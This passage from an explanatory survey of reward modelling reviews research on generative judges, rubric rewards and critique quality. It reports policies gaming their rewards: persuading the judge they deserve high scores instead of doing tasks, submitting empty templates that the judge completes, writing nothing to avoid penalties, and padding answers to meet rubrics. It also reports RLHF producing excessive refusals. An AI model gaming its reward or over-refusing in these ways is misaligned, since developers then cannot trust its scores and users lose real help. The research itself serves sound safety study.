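But the high gold scores were misleading. When the researchers read the outputs of the policy with the best results, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Across more than 100 examples, it consistently wrote text that persuaded the judge it deserved a high score. Adding rules against this to the gold judge's instructions didn't help. The same approach also worked on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, where the 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of creative writing comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5. A judge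 trained on an expert's reasoning may make the same mistakes as the expert, and training a policy against that judge will then produce outputs that fool both.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the opposite pattern in creative writing. Their reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories, but judges that named the better story without reasoning trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. The average gap in peak Elo rating was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. In a related test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

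The two studies may not conflict. The gold judge of Raychev and colleagues gave only a verdict, so their reasoning judges had no expert reasoning to imitate and learned only from whether their verdicts were right. Judges trained this way also failed for Liu and colleagues. In both studies, the judge that worked most like the gold judge did better, so the final ratings may partly measure resemblance to the gold judge. A small check with a different model as judge somewhat supports this. That model preferred the policies trained by verdict-only judges in just 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of those policies' best-rated stories also began with the same line.

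Judges that generate text may also do the policy's work for it. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes training a model to propose scientific ideas, using a judge that could see the abstract of a real paper for reference. The model began submitting an empty template. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract, compared it with that same abstract, and gave full marks for the match. The average reward stayed near zero for six rounds of training, then rose close to its maximum by the eleventh. The researchers found the problem by reading outputs that had received full marks.

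### Corrections learned from comparisons

A reward model can also produce corrections instead of scores. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues) calls this language feedback, although the training data are ordinary comparisons between responses, with no written comments. From each comparison, the reward model learns to output the preferred response, whether it is given the rejected response or the preferred one.

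To turn this into a reward, a program compares the policy's output with the reward model's version. Each token gets +1 until the two first differ. From that point on, a token gets −1 if the reward model would have chosen a different one there, and 0 if it would have chosen the same one. Suppose the policy writes "She wants to know whether to ask her boyfriend if he lied", and the reward model's version begins "She thinks her boyfriend lied". The word "She" gets +1 and "wants" gets −1. Unlike a single score, these per-token rewards show roughly where the summary started to go wrong.

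The method reduced two common side effects of RLHF, longer outputs and excessive refusals. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO with an ordinary reward model made summaries of dialogues 12% longer, while the method made them 1% shorter. In safety training with the ordinary reward model, the policy learned to refuse too much, and its helpfulness, as scored by a separate model, fell from −2.65 to −12.23. With the method, helpfulness fell only to −4.03, and safety improved more. Across three tasks and two model sizes, GPT-4 preferred the method's outputs to PPO's 76.9% of the time on average.

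Summing the token rewards into one score per response also beat ordinary PPO, so part of the benefit came from training the reward model to write corrections. The method used the same comparisons, so the improvement required no extra human effort.

Written feedback did not make the reward impossible to game. When Zhou and colleagues used only the negative scores, the smaller model avoided every penalty by writing nothing 68.5% of the time, and the larger model did so 86% of the time. The positive scores reduced this problem. The main experiments compare finished models and don't track quality over long training runs, so the method may still lead to over-optimisation, only later than with an ordinary reward model.

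### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics are a popular way to use written criteria in reinforcement learning. Each prompt has a list of weighted criteria, a model checks which ones the output meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight earned. The criteria are easier to inspect than a reward model's parameters, but the reward is still a single number from a model that can make mistakes.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions and separated the checking model's errors from faults in the rubrics. At regular points in training, they measured how many of the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit were rejected by all three of their reference models, which were stronger models from different companies.

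| Checking model | Medical: credits rejected | Science: credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

With the weaker checker, the reward kept rising after quality had stopped improving. The checker gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or covered the right topic but made a different claim. The stronger checker made the same kinds of mistakes about one-seventh as often.

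Better checking could not correct the rubrics. In the medical run with the stronger checker, the reference models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The probable reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward including something. A rubric for the boyfriend post could easily list the denial, the earlier lies and the woman's question, but it would be much harder to list every false or irrelevant statement that a summary might add. The policy can therefore increase its reward by writing longer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues say only that this explanation fits their data, since they did not retrain the model on more balanced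 rubrics.

They did find a cheap warning sign. For answers that the policy writes with the rubric in view, they calculate the average per token of

log π(answer | prompt) − log π(answer | prompt, rubric).

This number gets closer to zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs it closely followed the reference models' scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. Developers could therefore use it to decide when to stop training without running stronger judges, but it would not have helped them find the fault in the rubrics, because the reference scores came from the same rubrics.

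Other researchers have found similar problems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that the gold reward rises and then falls on prompts unlike those in training, as it does with ordinary reward models. It proposes ignoring some criteria at random at each step, so that the policy can't rely on any particular one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges known biases so that they could identify when a policy began to exploit one. This is difficult in ordinary training, where several biases act together.

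### Critics that are right for the wrong reasons

Methods that use critiques directly need sound critiques. Checking a critic's verdicts doesn't show that its critiques are sound, because a judge that picks between two answers will be right half the time by guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques with human critiques from *HelpSteer3*. They looked only at cases where the model had picked the right answer. The critique was flawed in 26.1% of these cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge.

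These flaws included false statements and trivial complaints that missed the main problem. In one example from the paper, a judge correctly preferred one of two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution, but praised the better one's structure and called both factually correct. The human critic had found historical errors in the worse one. The judge's critique would be useless or harmful for ILF, because a refinement that followed it would reorganise the text but keep the errors.

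The percentages are approximate because another model judged whether the critiques matched, and a critique that identified a real fault the human had missed would have counted as wrong. But asking a model directly whether a critique is sound seems to be less reliable. On 49 examples the researchers had labelled, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when asked directly and 92% when it compared the main points with a human critique. GPT-4o-mini was right only 27% of the time when asked directly.

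The researchers then trained judges with a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and a bonus if the critique also matched the human's main points. These judges became more accurate than judges trained on verdicts alone. So human comments can improve a reward model even when developers only need its verdicts.

But the bonus is another reward that the judge can exploit. The researchers didn't base it only on how many of the human's points the critique covered, because this tended to cause reward hacking. A judge could presumably raise that number by listing every fault it could think of. Since human critiques are expensive, the researchers also trained a second model to predict the bonus where no human critique existed, and had to keep updating it as the judge's critiques changed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, object that such methods often reduce critiques to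 scalar rewards and leave much of their detail unused. Their alternative also trains a second model, on a small set of human critiques, to guide the judge during training.

### Good feedback that models don't use

Sound critiques help only if the model acts on them. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this under nearly ideal conditions. A model attempted a problem, and GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, explained what was wrong without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, up to ten times, able to see all earlier attempts and explanations.

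Accuracy improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers estimated how well each model would have scored if it had used all the feedback correctly. Even the best models remained 15–25% below that level on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

They then sorted the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. The ranges in the table cover the two versions.

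| Test | Model didn't use good feedback | Feedback was faulty or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA | 86–100% | 0–14% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 72% | 25–28% |
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 63–65% | 28–31% |

A model sorted the errors, and it agreed with people on 96% of a sample. On the last two tests, faulty feedback accounted for at least a quarter of the remaining errors, even though the critic had the correct final answer. For AIME and GPQA, it also had a worked solution. Evidently, a critic that can tell an answer is wrong can't always explain why. But the shares for AIME are based on very few problems.

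The content of the feedback still mattered. On AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with full explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues couldn't explain why models failed to use the rest of the feedback. The failures weren't related to how confident a model was, how familiar the subject was or how many steps the problem needed, and different models kept failing on different questions. Making models discard answers they had already tried helped, but didn't close the gap.

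These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may use feedback better. The researchers did not train any model to respond to feedback. Song and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning on pairs of answers, with a critique in between, teaches models to do so, so at least some of the resistance probably comes from a lack of such training.
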